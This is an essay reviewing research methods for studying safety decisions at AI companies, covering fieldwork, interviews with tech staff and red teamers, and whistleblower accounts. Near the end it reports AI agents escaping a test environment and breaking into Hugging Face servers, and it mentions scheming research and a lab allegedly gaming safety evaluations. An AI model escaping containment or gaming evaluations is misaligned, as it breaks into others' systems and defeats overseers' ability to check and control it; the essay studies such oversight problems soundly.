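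American courts use statistical tools to help decide which defendants can go home before trial. People who debate the fairness of these tools usually ask whether the scores are biased. Barabas and colleagues, who took pretrial risk assessment as their example, asked instead about the people who hold power in the court system. This is sensible because a judge still decides whom to lock up, even when the score is perfectly fair.

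Deciding to study powerful people is easier than getting access to them. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya (2021), in *Beyond Algorithmic Bias*, took up Nader's call to study up by examining Google's search by image, which returns a label for any picture a user uploads. They wrote that the ideal method would be to study the designers, engineers and owners, but that Google's system was too opaque to make this feasible. Instead, they tested the algorithm on 24,100 portraits in two formats each and recorded the labels. The labels for white men were richer than those for women or people who were not white. To study up, they also tested it on pictures of powerful people in the tech industry.

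That is good evidence about a product, but Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya had to rely on Pierre Bourdieu's theory that people reproduce the culture they grew up in to infer the designers' attitudes from the labels. The labels may also have come largely from text that accompanies pictures on the web, and so be weak evidence of what anyone at Google knew or chose. Audits of AI models have the same limit, because an outsider can find a dangerous flaw in a released model without learning whether the company knew about it beforehand.

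### Getting tech workers to talk

*In the Walled Garden* (Scheuerman, 2024) is probably the most detailed account of trying to study people in the tech industry. It draws on three studies, with 86 participants and more than 400 hours of interviews and observation, that Scheuerman did as a third-party researcher, an outsider with no tie to the companies. It also covers work as a second-party researcher, an outsider who collaborates with a company under contract or an NDA.

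Scheuerman describes four challenges, starting with finding people to interview. Appeals on social media failed. Industry colleagues posted a call on Blind, an anonymous forum for verified tech employees, but it attracted mostly suspicion. Engineers and data scientists were harder to find online than executives or research scientists, and contract workers usually could not disclose whom they worked for. Introductions from insiders worked best, but Scheuerman spent a couple of years building those contacts and then about another year recruiting for a single study. Many participants knew little about the history of their own company's products, so a researcher trying to reconstruct a decision would need to interview several people who had worked on the same product.

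The second challenge was fear of NDAs. Workers worried about breaking their agreements by accident, and some still worried after leaving the job. One woman who had left a company over ethical concerns had never talked about her experience there, and told Scheuerman, "The NDA is really the fear." A researcher would most want to hear from workers during a new controversy, but some people who had agreed to an interview backed out when their company was caught up in one.

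One participant said the recruitment emails had led her colleagues to discuss privately whether it was safe to reply. One of them would have felt more comfortable if Scheuerman had signed an NDA. Another's rule of thumb was to discuss freely anything the company had published, but to speak about everything else only in the abstract unless the researcher was under NDA. A researcher who met only people who followed this rule would learn little beyond what the company had published.

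Workers also had no professional incentive to take part. A user experience researcher at a large company told Scheuerman, "The incentive structure is just to create products and ship it." Helping an outsider did not improve an employee's performance review, and some companies did not let staff accept payment for it. Scheuerman suggests offering something the employee's managers will value, such as a talk to the team or a short white paper. Those who did take part tended to believe in sharing knowledge, which Scheuerman acknowledges as a bias. A study of safety decisions would probably over-represent employees who already think the public should know more.

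Contracts and compliance reviews were the hardest challenge, and they affected Scheuerman even as a second-party researcher. At one large company, colleagues asked numerous data teams and lawyers how they could interview the contract workers who labelled its data, and learned that they couldn't without renegotiating the workers' contracts. Companies also reviewed research before it began and again before publication. Legal reviewers checked for liability, and communications reviewers checked for trade secrets and anything that made the company look bad.

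One of these reviews changed a study of content moderators, the people who remove harmful posts. Scheuerman and an industry team wanted to measure moderators' physiological reactions to what they saw. The company approved interviews, surveys and a card-sorting exercise but refused the physiological measurements, partly because knowing the results might expose it to legal claims. The refusal ruled out the method most likely to produce an awkward finding, so the company had no need to suppress one later.

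In another case, Scheuerman did research under an NDA and published it with the company team's permission and guidance. The company later revoked access to the data. Scheuerman advises other researchers to write up their results quickly and, if they cannot keep anonymised copies of the data, to make anonymised notes. Notes allow the work to be published, but nobody can return to the original data when a critic questions the interpretation. Another study, on how people in computer vision regarded identity characteristics, never appeared because Scheuerman did not have permission to publish it and colleagues at the company had no reason to help.

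Scheuerman accepts that researchers often have to hide the company's identity to publish anything. That may be reasonable if the aim is to describe how the industry works, but it does not fulfill Nader's democratic purpose, which requires naming the company.

None of this research studies named frontier developers. Scheuerman worked mainly on computer vision and data labelling, and the participants ranged from freelancers to an executive at a small company. Some of the findings evidently apply to frontier developers too. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity for fear of professional retaliation, recalls the company's publication review as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. He said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and that researchers avoided projects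 they did not expect to get cleared. He is only one source, but his account closely matches Scheuerman's.

People at a frontier developer are probably easier to find, since many of its researchers put their names on papers, post online and go to conferences. But it is probably harder to get them to talk about an unreleased model, because that information is worth more to competitors.

### Reasons for secrecy

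AI companies have good reasons to keep some things from a fieldworker. A rival could copy a training method, and Scheuerman concedes that companies will always put their intellectual property ahead of outside research. An observer with a staff badge and a laptop full of notes is also a security risk, because they give attackers another way in.

The third reason is misuse. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) discusses information hazards, meaning knowledge that could help someone cause harm. If a company tests whether its model can help make a biological weapon, the most informative part of the record may be the answers that would help someone make one. Navaie accepts information hazards and commercial confidentiality as constraints on openness, and proposes four levels of disclosure to reconcile them with transparency.

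Secrecy is not the only reason claims about AI safety go unchecked. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten published papers on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave acceptably, and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. The papers were public, so confidentiality had not stopped anyone from at least trying to check those claims. Ten papers coded by one person are a small basis for a general conclusion.

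The reasons for secrecy also apply to some parts of a decision much more than to others. A technique for getting dangerous answers out of a model should stay private, but an attacker would probably gain little from learning that the testers asked for two more weeks and got three days. The scientists Gusterson studied at Livermore could describe what a nuclear test was like without describing the warhead, and an AI company could make a similar distinction. However, the company's own reviewers would probably decide what to withhold, and in Scheuerman's account the same communications review protects both trade secrets and reputation.

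### Inside a development team

Researchers have done participant observation in teams that build AI products. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), the first author joined a team that was working with teaching experts to develop a system based on a large language model. They attended meetings, joined informal discussions and watched the developers and experts work out what counted as good performance. Resources were limited, and the criteria changed as the work went on. Observation is useful in such conditions because a final report may list only the criteria the team kept.

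The main researcher for *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) was already the company's AI Governance Officer. Eight colleagues took part in a workshop during paid hours, on the understanding that declining to take part in the research would not affect their jobs. An outside researcher helped run the workshop and took independent notes, and the company reviewed the manuscript only for proprietary or commercially sensitive information. These precautions are sensible, but it may still be awkward to refuse a colleague whose job is to oversee how the company uses AI.

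No published study appears to use participant observation of a release or testing decision inside a frontier developer. A company may have hosted a fieldworker privately, and someone may be doing such a study now. Until one is published, nobody outside these companies can compare the procedures in their safety frameworks with a trained observer's account of what happened.

Public institutions have sometimes been more open. danah boyd, a researcher at Microsoft, spent four years embedded in the US Census Bureau to learn what makes data legitimate (boyd and Doyuran 2025, *A Sociology of Dragons*). Census records are highly confidential too, so sensitive information alone does not rule out long fieldwork. But the bureau is a public agency, the kind of institution Nader expected researchers to be able to enter.

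Restricted access is only one reason for the gap. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research with human participants. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time as the biggest barrier at 2.6, followed by funding at 2.3 and access to participants at 1.8. The study focused on research into how AI affects people and did not ask about fieldwork at developers, but these barriers would affect such fieldwork at least as much.

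The researchers wanted to do more of this work, and they preferred field studies to laboratory ones. One told Bo and colleagues that a field study depends on building partnerships and might take ten times as long for a smaller result. Another said a computational paper cost under $1,000, while a third had lost the grant for a $300,000 study of people using AI. Some had advisers who discouraged research with human participants, much as Nader's department chair had discouraged her work on energy experts. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" the questions that mattered while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research.

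About 71 per cent of those surveyed were academics, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they reached too few industry researchers. The survey therefore cannot show whether people inside AI companies would welcome a fieldworker. It does suggest that few AI safety researchers would have the time, money and training to spend a year inside a company if one let them in.

### Outside the office

Researchers who can't get inside a company can still try what Gusterson called polymorphous engagement, collecting material wherever the people they study meet or write. AI researchers are good subjects for this method because much of their intellectual life takes place on public forums and at social events.

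Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the community of people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. They call it an epistemic community, meaning one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of its ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. The study covers the community's web forums and career advice, its forecasts about AI, its safety research, and its prize competitions.

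Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence* and follows debates about AI and humanity's future on online forums. The student then takes a job building language models at a tech company and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. They present this path as similar to the one many real people have taken.

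If they are right, some safety staff join the company with firm views about which dangers matter, and this could influence what it tests for. But companies may also test for similar dangers because they copy each other or expect regulators to ask. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to know who proposed each test and who objected, and they can't learn that from forums and prize competitions.

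Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco writer and former Substack product manager, gets closer to the staff. What she calls her "anthropology of disruption" includes interviewing AI researchers and eavesdropping at house parties. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in June 2026, she described a personal project of "AI ethnographies", off-the-record conversations of about an hour with researchers at frontier developers, some of them friends or acquaintances and others strangers.

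Sun asked people building AI what advice they would give an ordinary American 17-year-old who was getting Bs at school. Almost all, whatever their politics, had no idea and thought few jobs would be left. When she asked why they were building the technology anyway, the more common answer was that a world with cured diseases and cheap goods would be worth the disruption. Many also thought that somebody would build it regardless, so they might as well try to make it safer and ensure their own financial security. A few influential people in the wider AI scene seemed indifferent to whether humans stayed in charge, though Sun did not think this view was common at the companies.

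Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, wondered whether some of this was posturing. Sun agreed that people are often making an edgy joke when they talk about a "permanent underclass", meaning those who will supposedly have no economic power once AI does most of the work. But young workers had told her that they joined AI companies because they feared ending up in it. A friend of Sun's who was doing a doctorate at Berkeley said that about half her cohort had decided to graduate early to take such jobs, and that students were choosing dissertation topics with those jobs in mind.

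A career change is better evidence than the jokes alone, since it takes more commitment than repeating a meme. It is still hard to separate fear of the future from the appeal of a very large salary, as Sun partly concedes. Fieldwork of this kind can show who wants to work at the companies and how they explain the choice. Who wants to work there affects who will make later decisions.

Sun also makes the stronger claim that so few people shape frontier AI that their personal beliefs can determine large decisions. For example, she attributes Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese companies, against its commercial interest, to the principles of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. She also cites the investor Luke Nosek, who backed DeepMind early because he believed in artificial general intelligence when other investors thought the idea was crazy.

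In both cases the belief fits well with a decision that was already known. Predicting a decision from a belief is much harder. Someone who knew that a chief executive feared both misuse and losing to a rival could not predict from this whether the company would release its next model on Tuesday or in three weeks. Beliefs that nearly everyone at a company shares are even less useful, because they cannot explain why the company delayed one model and not another.

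Practical obstacles also keep fieldwork around a company from reaching the meeting where managers approve a release. The researcher at the party may not have been invited to that meeting, and someone who was invited is probably under an NDA. Sun's conversations were off the record, so readers cannot check them or tell how senior each speaker was. The decision may also happen outside the meeting. A conference panel description on NomadIT suggests that interviews, observation and document analysis all have trouble with AI development because the work is so dispersed. A release might be settled in a chat thread, as people react to test results, before the meeting begins.

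### Friends, funders and critics

Fieldworkers who get close to AI researchers often have ties to them. Transformer reports that it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a frontier developer. Funding also comes from a small circle. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

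The people Transformer interviewed said researchers generally handle these conflicts in good faith, which is plausible. A greater danger than bad faith is that a fieldworker who shares a social circle with the staff may take too much for granted, as researchers who study fellow experts may, or leave out a detail that would embarrass a friend.

Sun's supporters have included the Omidyar Network, Emergent Ventures and paying subscribers. She does not consider herself part of any camp, and her newsletter has no outside editor. This gives her a lot of freedom, but an editor might have pressed her on how representative her friends are. Her interviewer was not a complete outsider either, since Transformer lists 80,000 Hours among the organisations affiliated with effective altruism.

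Job prospects create another tie. Transformer puts the average computer science doctoral stipend at about a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff, and Sun has seen many independent writers and policy thinkers leave for AI companies. Junior researchers may want to keep that option open even if they aren't applying for jobs.

Scheuerman had held temporary industry contracts and reassured potential participants that there was no intention of publishing anything to harm them or their companies. That promise is fair in a study of everyday work practices, but it might be impossible to keep in a study of release decisions, because the main finding could be that a company cut its tests short. A narrower promise would protect the participants but not the company's reputation.

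Refusing the industry's money has a drawback too. boyd founded Data & Society, a research institute that took corporate funding in its early years. In her interview with Doyuran, she recalls that companies were more willing than traditional philanthropies to risk funding in-depth research, and that the institute has not been able to fund as much of it since. Slow fieldwork is expensive, so a rule against corporate money may make researchers more independent but leave them with fewer findings.

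Shared convictions are harder to disclose than funding, and their effect is harder to predict. Transformer quotes a warning that worried researchers may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, from a paper on "scheming", the possibility that AI systems secretly pursue their own aims. A fieldworker with the same worries might trust a company's safety team too readily because the team talks about AI in familiar terms. The fieldworker could just as well judge the company more harshly than a neutral visitor would when it takes a risk.

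Critics have more trouble getting into AI companies. The study by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in a special issue whose editors thought the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limited what computer scientists could publish, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. A company that looks up the contributors might well turn them away. Critics may notice things that a friendlier visitor would miss, as Nader expected of indignant students, but mostly in material that is already public.

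Staff also tend to judge academics as a group. The head of data science at a small AI company told Scheuerman that academics imagined people in business as greedy and soulless, and other participants assumed that researchers, like journalists, wanted a "clickbait headline". Scheuerman encountered this distrust during a wave of articles about AI ethics, so a critic's paper may make it harder for the next researcher to recruit participants, even if that researcher disagrees with the paper.

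## Research interviews with AI company staff and leaders

A researcher who cannot watch a decision can still ask people about it afterwards. Several teams have interviewed people who build or test AI models, mostly about their opinions or everyday work. None of these studies reconstructs a particular release, test or budget at a named frontier developer, the way Gusterson used ten interviews to reconstruct the 1993 meeting on nuclear testing.

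### Forecasts from inside the companies

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, had more access to frontier developers than most interviewers. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers, seven of whom worked at frontier AI companies and four of whom had left one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Participants' employers included Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but the paper does not link answers to companies. All eleven current and former frontier staff were research scientists, so the study includes no interviews with the executives who approve releases.

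The team wrote to 182 people, and about one in seven accepted. Seven participants had published on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Eight came from related conference workshops. The other ten came through professional contacts and earlier participants, whom the interviewers asked to suggest people who might disagree with them. Participants were anonymous by default and could skip questions and review their quotations before publication.

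The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether AI would automate AI research, how companies would deploy such systems, and what governments should do about the risks. Twenty of the 25 participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

The question closest to a release decision was whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the twenty participants who addressed it clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government. The figure in the paper's abstract is higher, with 17 of 25 expecting companies or governments to reserve such systems increasingly for internal use. The gap may be due to the abstract's looser wording and its inclusion of everyone interviewed. Claude, Anthropic's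 AI model, sorted the transcripts into these categories. A human reader might have sorted a few differently, which would noticeably change the proportions because there were only twenty answers.

The participants' reasons for expecting companies to withhold or release a model are more useful than the count. In twelve interviews, participants said a released model would help competitors. In ten, they said computing power is limited, so a company that serves customers has less for its own research. One former employee of a frontier developer estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do $1 million worth of a researcher's work. Participants in ten interviews also gave a reason for release, saying companies need revenue to satisfy investors. A startup founder thought people overrated the chance of secrecy because of this need for revenue. One scientist at a frontier developer expected the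 government to intervene if a company tried to keep such a model to itself, and said "the FBI would raid them".

These are opinions about what the industry will do, and none of the participants described a choice they had made. The opinions still give later interviewers a list of considerations to ask about. This is useful because outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about external releases, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

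All the study's participants at frontier companies reported regular discussions of recursive improvement at work, and one was impressed that leaders raised their worries openly and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics were more likely to fear that colleagues would think they were cranks. But a company can discuss a danger regularly without ever delaying a model because of it, and the interviewers did not ask for an example of the discussions changing a decision.

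### How testers describe their work

Two other studies are about red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. With a language model, this usually involves writing prompts meant to draw out harmful answers.

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) chose interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* partly because fieldwork would have been difficult. Companies often do their red teaming in confidential settings, and academics tend to keep their projects confidential until publication. The researchers also wanted to know why testers made the choices they did, which is hard to learn by watching them work.

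Researchers searched public repositories for collections of adversarial prompts and found 107 suitable people who had worked on them. They ranked these people by downloads, citations and similar measures, invited 76 and interviewed 22, promising confidentiality and anonymity. Fifteen interviewees were PhD students, and one was still in high school. Only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part, compared with 19 of the other 60. The study therefore shows how people build publicly available tests but shows very little about testing inside a frontier developer.

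Its best idea is a precaution against idealised recall, people's tendency to remember their work as tidier than it was. The researchers read each participant's papers and any public dataset descriptions before the interview, then asked about the choices and limitations in that work. For example, a tester who had published a list of English prompts would find it awkward to claim that the project covered every kind of user.

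The 22 interviewees described their working practice. Twenty thought of red teaming as a search through a practically endless space of prompts, and judged it largely by how often attacks succeeded and how much of the space they covered. The other two treated it as detecting inappropriate content. Nineteen worked with single prompts and only three with longer exchanges. The study cannot show whether company testers have similar habits, but if they do, a model could score well and still behave badly late in a long conversation.

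For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about red teaming and the workplaces where it is done. They recruited them through LinkedIn, X, WeChat, Discord and participants' own contacts. The group included testers at technology companies, contractors, university researchers, a product manager and an outside expert on government work. Their average age was 26, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. The paper identifies participants by number and gives their type of employer but no names. The interviewers asked what a typical day looked like, how participants tested for harmful content, how they worked with other departments, and how they coped with disturbing material.

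Eleven participants described testing that began only after colleagues had built the software, and four described testing just before release. Serious findings were unwelcome by then because they meant expensive changes and perhaps a delay. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the blue team (the colleagues defending the system) win. Another said that after he and his colleagues found a way to pause the sensors feeding an AI weather system, angry managers ordered them to stop the attacks.

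Staffing was also lopsided. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team, and in another the entire red team was four part-time interns. An engineer at an e-commerce company said it aimed to be the second worst in the industry on AI safety, because regulators would probably look at the worst.

The contractors' stories come closer than anything else in these studies to an account of a particular decision. They include no dates or company names, and Ren and colleagues did not interview the managers involved, who might have had a better reason for ending the exercise. The products, which included a shopping service and an app for trying on clothes and makeup, were also much smaller than a frontier model. Still, the explanation doesn't depend on the country or the product. Bad test results will be disruptive anywhere if testing starts after the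 launch date is fixed, so a researcher could usefully ask a frontier developer when its testers first saw a model and when managers set the launch date.

### Private worries and public opinions

Gladstone AI, a private company, conducted an earlier and much larger set of interviews for a report on the national security risks of advanced AI. The US State Department commissioned the report, and Gladstone published it in March 2024. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Gladstone published excerpts from what some employees had said privately, without naming them or their companies.

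One of these employees thought a lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another worried that a lab lacked adequate measures to contain an artificial general intelligence, even though the lab expected to build one fairly soon. Many technical staff privately judged their companies' security too weak to stop a determined thief from stealing the models. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab believed it was gaming its safety evaluations.

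The last claim, which is about conduct, would be important if anyone could check it, but readers cannot tell which company or evaluation the expert meant, or whether the expert had seen the gaming or inferred it. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, described the project as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations were on course to avoid catastrophe. Such a project attracts worried people, so it can show that serious worry existed inside the leading companies in 2023 and 2024 but not how common it was. Harris also said that many people stayed anonymous because they expected to lose influence over later decisions if they spoke out publicly.

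People are much more willing to be named when the questions are general. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and quoted many of them by name on when human-level AI would arrive, how it might cause a catastrophe and what mistakes their field had made. Employers have little reason to punish these opinions about strategy.

AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has designed an anonymous survey, with an optional interview, for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what stops people from raising concerns and how companies evaluate concerns in practice. To protect respondents' identities, AIWI doesn't require them to name their employer and urges them to use a personal device on a private network.

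AIWI plans to keep impostors out of its anonymous survey partly by asking trivia that only insiders would know. It promises to collect no metadata, but its checks include monitoring "metadata on survey completion." A cautious employee could reasonably want that explained before taking part. AIWI intends to publish a report but not to compare companies, so the survey could reveal common obstacles across the industry without helping anyone judge a particular release.

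### What people say and what they do

Sociologists disagree about how much interviews can prove. In *Talk Is Cheap*, Jerolmack and Khan (2014) argued that many of their colleagues commit an "attitudinal fallacy" by inferring how people behave in real situations from what they say about themselves.

In the 1930s, Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. Only one of the 251 hotels, restaurants and campgrounds they visited refused to serve them. When LaPiere asked the same proprietors six months later whether they would accept a Chinese guest, only one said yes. In a more recent study, employers' answers to a survey implied that 61.7 per cent would call back a black applicant with a criminal record. When black men with criminal records applied for real jobs, 14.7 per cent of employers called them back.

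The hotel owners behaved better than they said they would, and the employers behaved worse. Researchers studying AI companies therefore can't correct for such gaps simply by discounting whatever executives claim. An employee who portrays a company as reckless could also be mistaken about its conduct.

Jerolmack and Khan do not think most of these people were lying. In their view, people do not hold stable attitudes that a clever interviewer can extract. People act with others under the pressures of a particular moment, and an interview has different pressures. When a researcher asked factory workers how often they attended union meetings, they seemed instead to report how often it was appropriate to attend. An AI researcher may sincerely tell an interviewer that she would object to a rushed test, then say nothing the night before a launch with six tired colleagues in the room.

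An explanation can be partly true and still mislead. Jerolmack and Khan describe a man in Philadelphia who blamed an arrest warrant for his absence from Parents' Day at his son's school. Police were arresting wanted men in ordinary places, but he also owed the school money, and once he had paid, he went proudly to a parent-teacher conference. People at AI companies can use competition as a similar explanation. Rivals do move quickly, so "we had to keep up" will sound plausible for any decision, including one that had more to do with a manager's bonus or a missed deadline.

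Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, replied that the critics were asking too narrow a question. Interviews can show how people classify the world, whom they respect, what they hope for and what they think a good person does. An observer cannot simply see these things, or see why someone acted as they did. They added that much of any situation is invisible to those present. A fieldworker may have to ask to learn that someone in the room has a prison record or a family who will help in an emergency. In a release meeting, the hidden fact might be that a vice-president has already promised the model to a large customer.

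A third reply, from *Interviews and Inference* (Tavory 2020), is that talk often helps set up the action it describes. This seems especially true of leaders. A chief executive who tells the whole staff that a model won't be released until its tests are finished makes an early release more embarrassing.

The two sides differ less over how to study safety decisions than their papers' titles suggest. Jerolmack and Khan accept that interviews can help reconstruct past events, or practices that a researcher cannot observe, while Lamont and Swidler accept that observation is better for studying how people interact. Neither side would treat an employee's general opinion of a company's safety culture as a record of what the company did. Most of the interviews with AI staff consist of general opinions, so they are best used as evidence of what people in the industry believe.

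Staffing is evidence of a company's priorities that does not depend on how anyone describes them. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) compared the companies' statements with a rough estimate of their staffing and suggested that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. A headcount is closer to what a company does than a promise is, but it still depends on someone's judgment about which jobs count as safety. An interviewer could help with this by asking people what they worked on last month.

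### Rehearsal, self-selection and partial knowledge

An elite interview is a research interview with someone who holds power or rare inside knowledge. It has all the difficulties of ordinary interviewing and some that come from the interviewee's position.

The first problem is rehearsal, because a company's leaders have usually explained a release many times to staff, investors and reporters before a researcher interviews them. Lamont and Swidler warn that interviews encourage coherent stories anyway, because a life told in hindsight seems to have a direction that it lacked at the time. Accounts of a release decision are probably distorted in the same way. A leader might describe three weeks of argument, with two reversals and a test that nobody could get to run, as an orderly process that left everyone satisfied.

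The usual remedy for a rehearsed account is to ask for particulars. When people offered Swidler a generalisation, she asked for an example, and she sometimes challenged their reasoning more aggressively than standard technique recommends. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues tied their questions to published work, which also helps but needs adjusting for company executives. Unlike an academic's paper, which is a record of the work, a system card has been through legal and communications review and may itself be the rehearsed account. An executive asked to go through it may just recite it. It is better to ask about omissions and revisions, such as a test left out of the card or a sentence changed late. Field and colleagues let participants review their quotations, which probably makes people more willing to talk but gives a careful executive another chance to polish their answers.

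The second difficulty is that informants choose themselves. Scheuerman's recruitment problems show how few tech workers will talk, and those who do may differ from those who refuse. How they differ depends on the invitation. Gladstone attracted people with worries. Field and colleagues recruited partly among authors and workshop participants who already worked on recursive improvement, so it isn't surprising that most interviewees considered the subject urgent, and the researchers don't claim a consensus. A study that a company helped to arrange might attract its most contented staff.

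Those who agree to talk may hold back. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that employees questioned by outside reviewers may worry about their NDAs, and may also censor themselves when everyone would gain from a successful launch or a higher share price. It recommends that interviews be private and credibly anonymous, and that managers explain exactly what staff may disclose. A reviewer hired by the company can ask for that explanation, but an independent researcher usually can't and has to rely on each employee's own understanding of what the contract forbids.

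Interviewers are not a random sample either. Field and colleagues found some participants through contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. Wan worked on the red teaming study as an intern at IBM, which also employed one of her co-authors. Bo and colleagues surveyed fellow researchers about human research, and three members of the team also engage with technical AI safety. Such ties may make an interviewer slow to ask basic questions, such as why the company has to release the model at all.

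The third difficulty is compartmentalised knowledge. People inside a large organisation know their own part well and the rest mostly by rumour. One participant in the study by Ren and colleagues worked on a social media platform's AI in a team of four. Each member monitored a different list of keywords, and their discussions did not go beyond the lists. He could have described his own list very well. The engineer at the e-commerce company had confident views on why Microsoft and Baidu could afford more security than their rivals, and she may be right, but she was speaking as an informed outsider.

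A scientist at a frontier developer who did not attend a release decision knows about it only indirectly. The interviewer should therefore record whether the informant witnessed each thing she describes, read about it, heard about it from a colleague or guessed it. This takes a few extra seconds per answer. If the Gladstone report had included this information for its claim about gamed evaluations, readers could have judged the claim much better.

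More interviews will not solve the problem if all the informants have the same job. Thirty research scientists who learned of a release from the same company-wide message amount to roughly one source. Gusterson's ten witnesses were more useful because they had all been present and were not all on the same side.

### From a vague question to a dated one

"Does your company take safety seriously?" is a natural question, but the answers are nearly useless to a researcher. Employees can take "safety" to refer to model theft, suicidal users or human extinction, and "seriously" has no fixed standard. The question also sounds like a test of loyalty. Like the factory workers, people are likely to answer a different question, perhaps whether they are the sort of person who would work for an irresponsible company. Nearly everyone can say yes to the original question, and a "no" gives the researcher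 nothing to investigate.

A better interview starts with one decision that has a date. OpenAI's partial pause of work on Astra in August 2026 is a good candidate, because somebody had to choose which activities to stop. An interviewer could ask a member of staff:

1. When did you first hear that the tests could not rule out Critical capability, and what was still open at that point?
2. Who took part in deciding which activities to pause? Were you there, and was anyone missing whom you would have expected?
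3. Which document did people work from, and what changed between the first version you saw and the last?
4. What would have led the company to pause all work on the model? Had anyone written that down before the results came in?

The date in the first question makes it harder for the informant to construct her account from the known outcome. If she first heard about the problem from the public announcement, she cannot describe how the company reached its decision, but the interviewer can ask about what she does know, such as whether her own work stopped the next morning.

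The second question establishes how she knows and whom to interview next. OpenAI's framework names the advisers and the final decision-maker, so the interviewer can ask whether, in practice, the Safety Advisory Group met before or after someone made the choice. Other companies provide less detail. Stelling and colleagues examined one framework that divides governance into planning, evaluating and deciding, and promises to involve senior decision-makers throughout, but does not give enough detail about which bodies they sit on. For that framework, the interviewer would first have to ask who these people are.

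Asking about a specific document helps informants remember details. OpenAI's rules call for a Capabilities Report, and an informant who remembers one may also remember that it arrived an hour before the meeting, or that a table disappeared from it. An informant who has never heard of such a report may have been too junior to see it, but if the head of the testing team hasn't heard of it either, the company may not have followed its rules.

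The fourth question, "What would have stopped you?", is the most important and the easiest to get wrong. It is hypothetical, like the survey of employers, and a sincere answer may be no better a guide to conduct. An interviewer can instead ask about the past, such as whether anyone had written down a stopping point beforehand or whether a test result had stopped something on an earlier occasion. If the informant can describe such an occasion, with a month and a model, there is some support for the claim that results can stop a release. If no one can think of one, the company may have been lucky with its results, or its tests may never have been able to stop a release.

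The same approach works for budgets. An interviewer can ask how much computing power a safety team requested for a given quarter, how much it received and who refused the rest, rather than whether safety has enough resources.

Precise questions are harder to answer under an NDA, and a precise answer can identify the person who gave it. An interviewer can reduce the pressure by starting with what the company has published and by making it easy to refuse. The interview guide in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a study of why people do or don't run certain evaluations, invites participants to say when they are not permitted to answer. Recording "I may not say" separately from "I don't know" is useful because the first suggests that there is something to find, and the second that the researcher needs a different informant.

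Suppose a safety researcher remembers that managers had made the decision about the pause before the advisory group met, while a product manager remembers the group arguing about it for two hours. Both may be honest, and both may be right if the group was arguing about a decision already made. The interviewer can ask each of them again for the day, the hour and the message that announced the outcome. If only five people received that message, the interviewer may be unable to publish its contents but will know that it exists.

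## What former staff, whistleblowers and reporters' sources disclose

Some of the most specific claims about safety decisions come from people who spoke without their employer's permission. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the New York Times, two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and the executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October letter to OpenAI in which twenty House Democrats cited the Times report.

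Companies rarely publish exchanges like this one, with a warning, a refusal and a reason for the refusal. The lawmakers noted that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from one of them in August. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. This suggests that better monitoring would have left time to act, which fits the employees' warning. But catching an incident in a replay is easier than catching it live, and the result doesn't confirm what the executives said.

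### What an employee risks by talking

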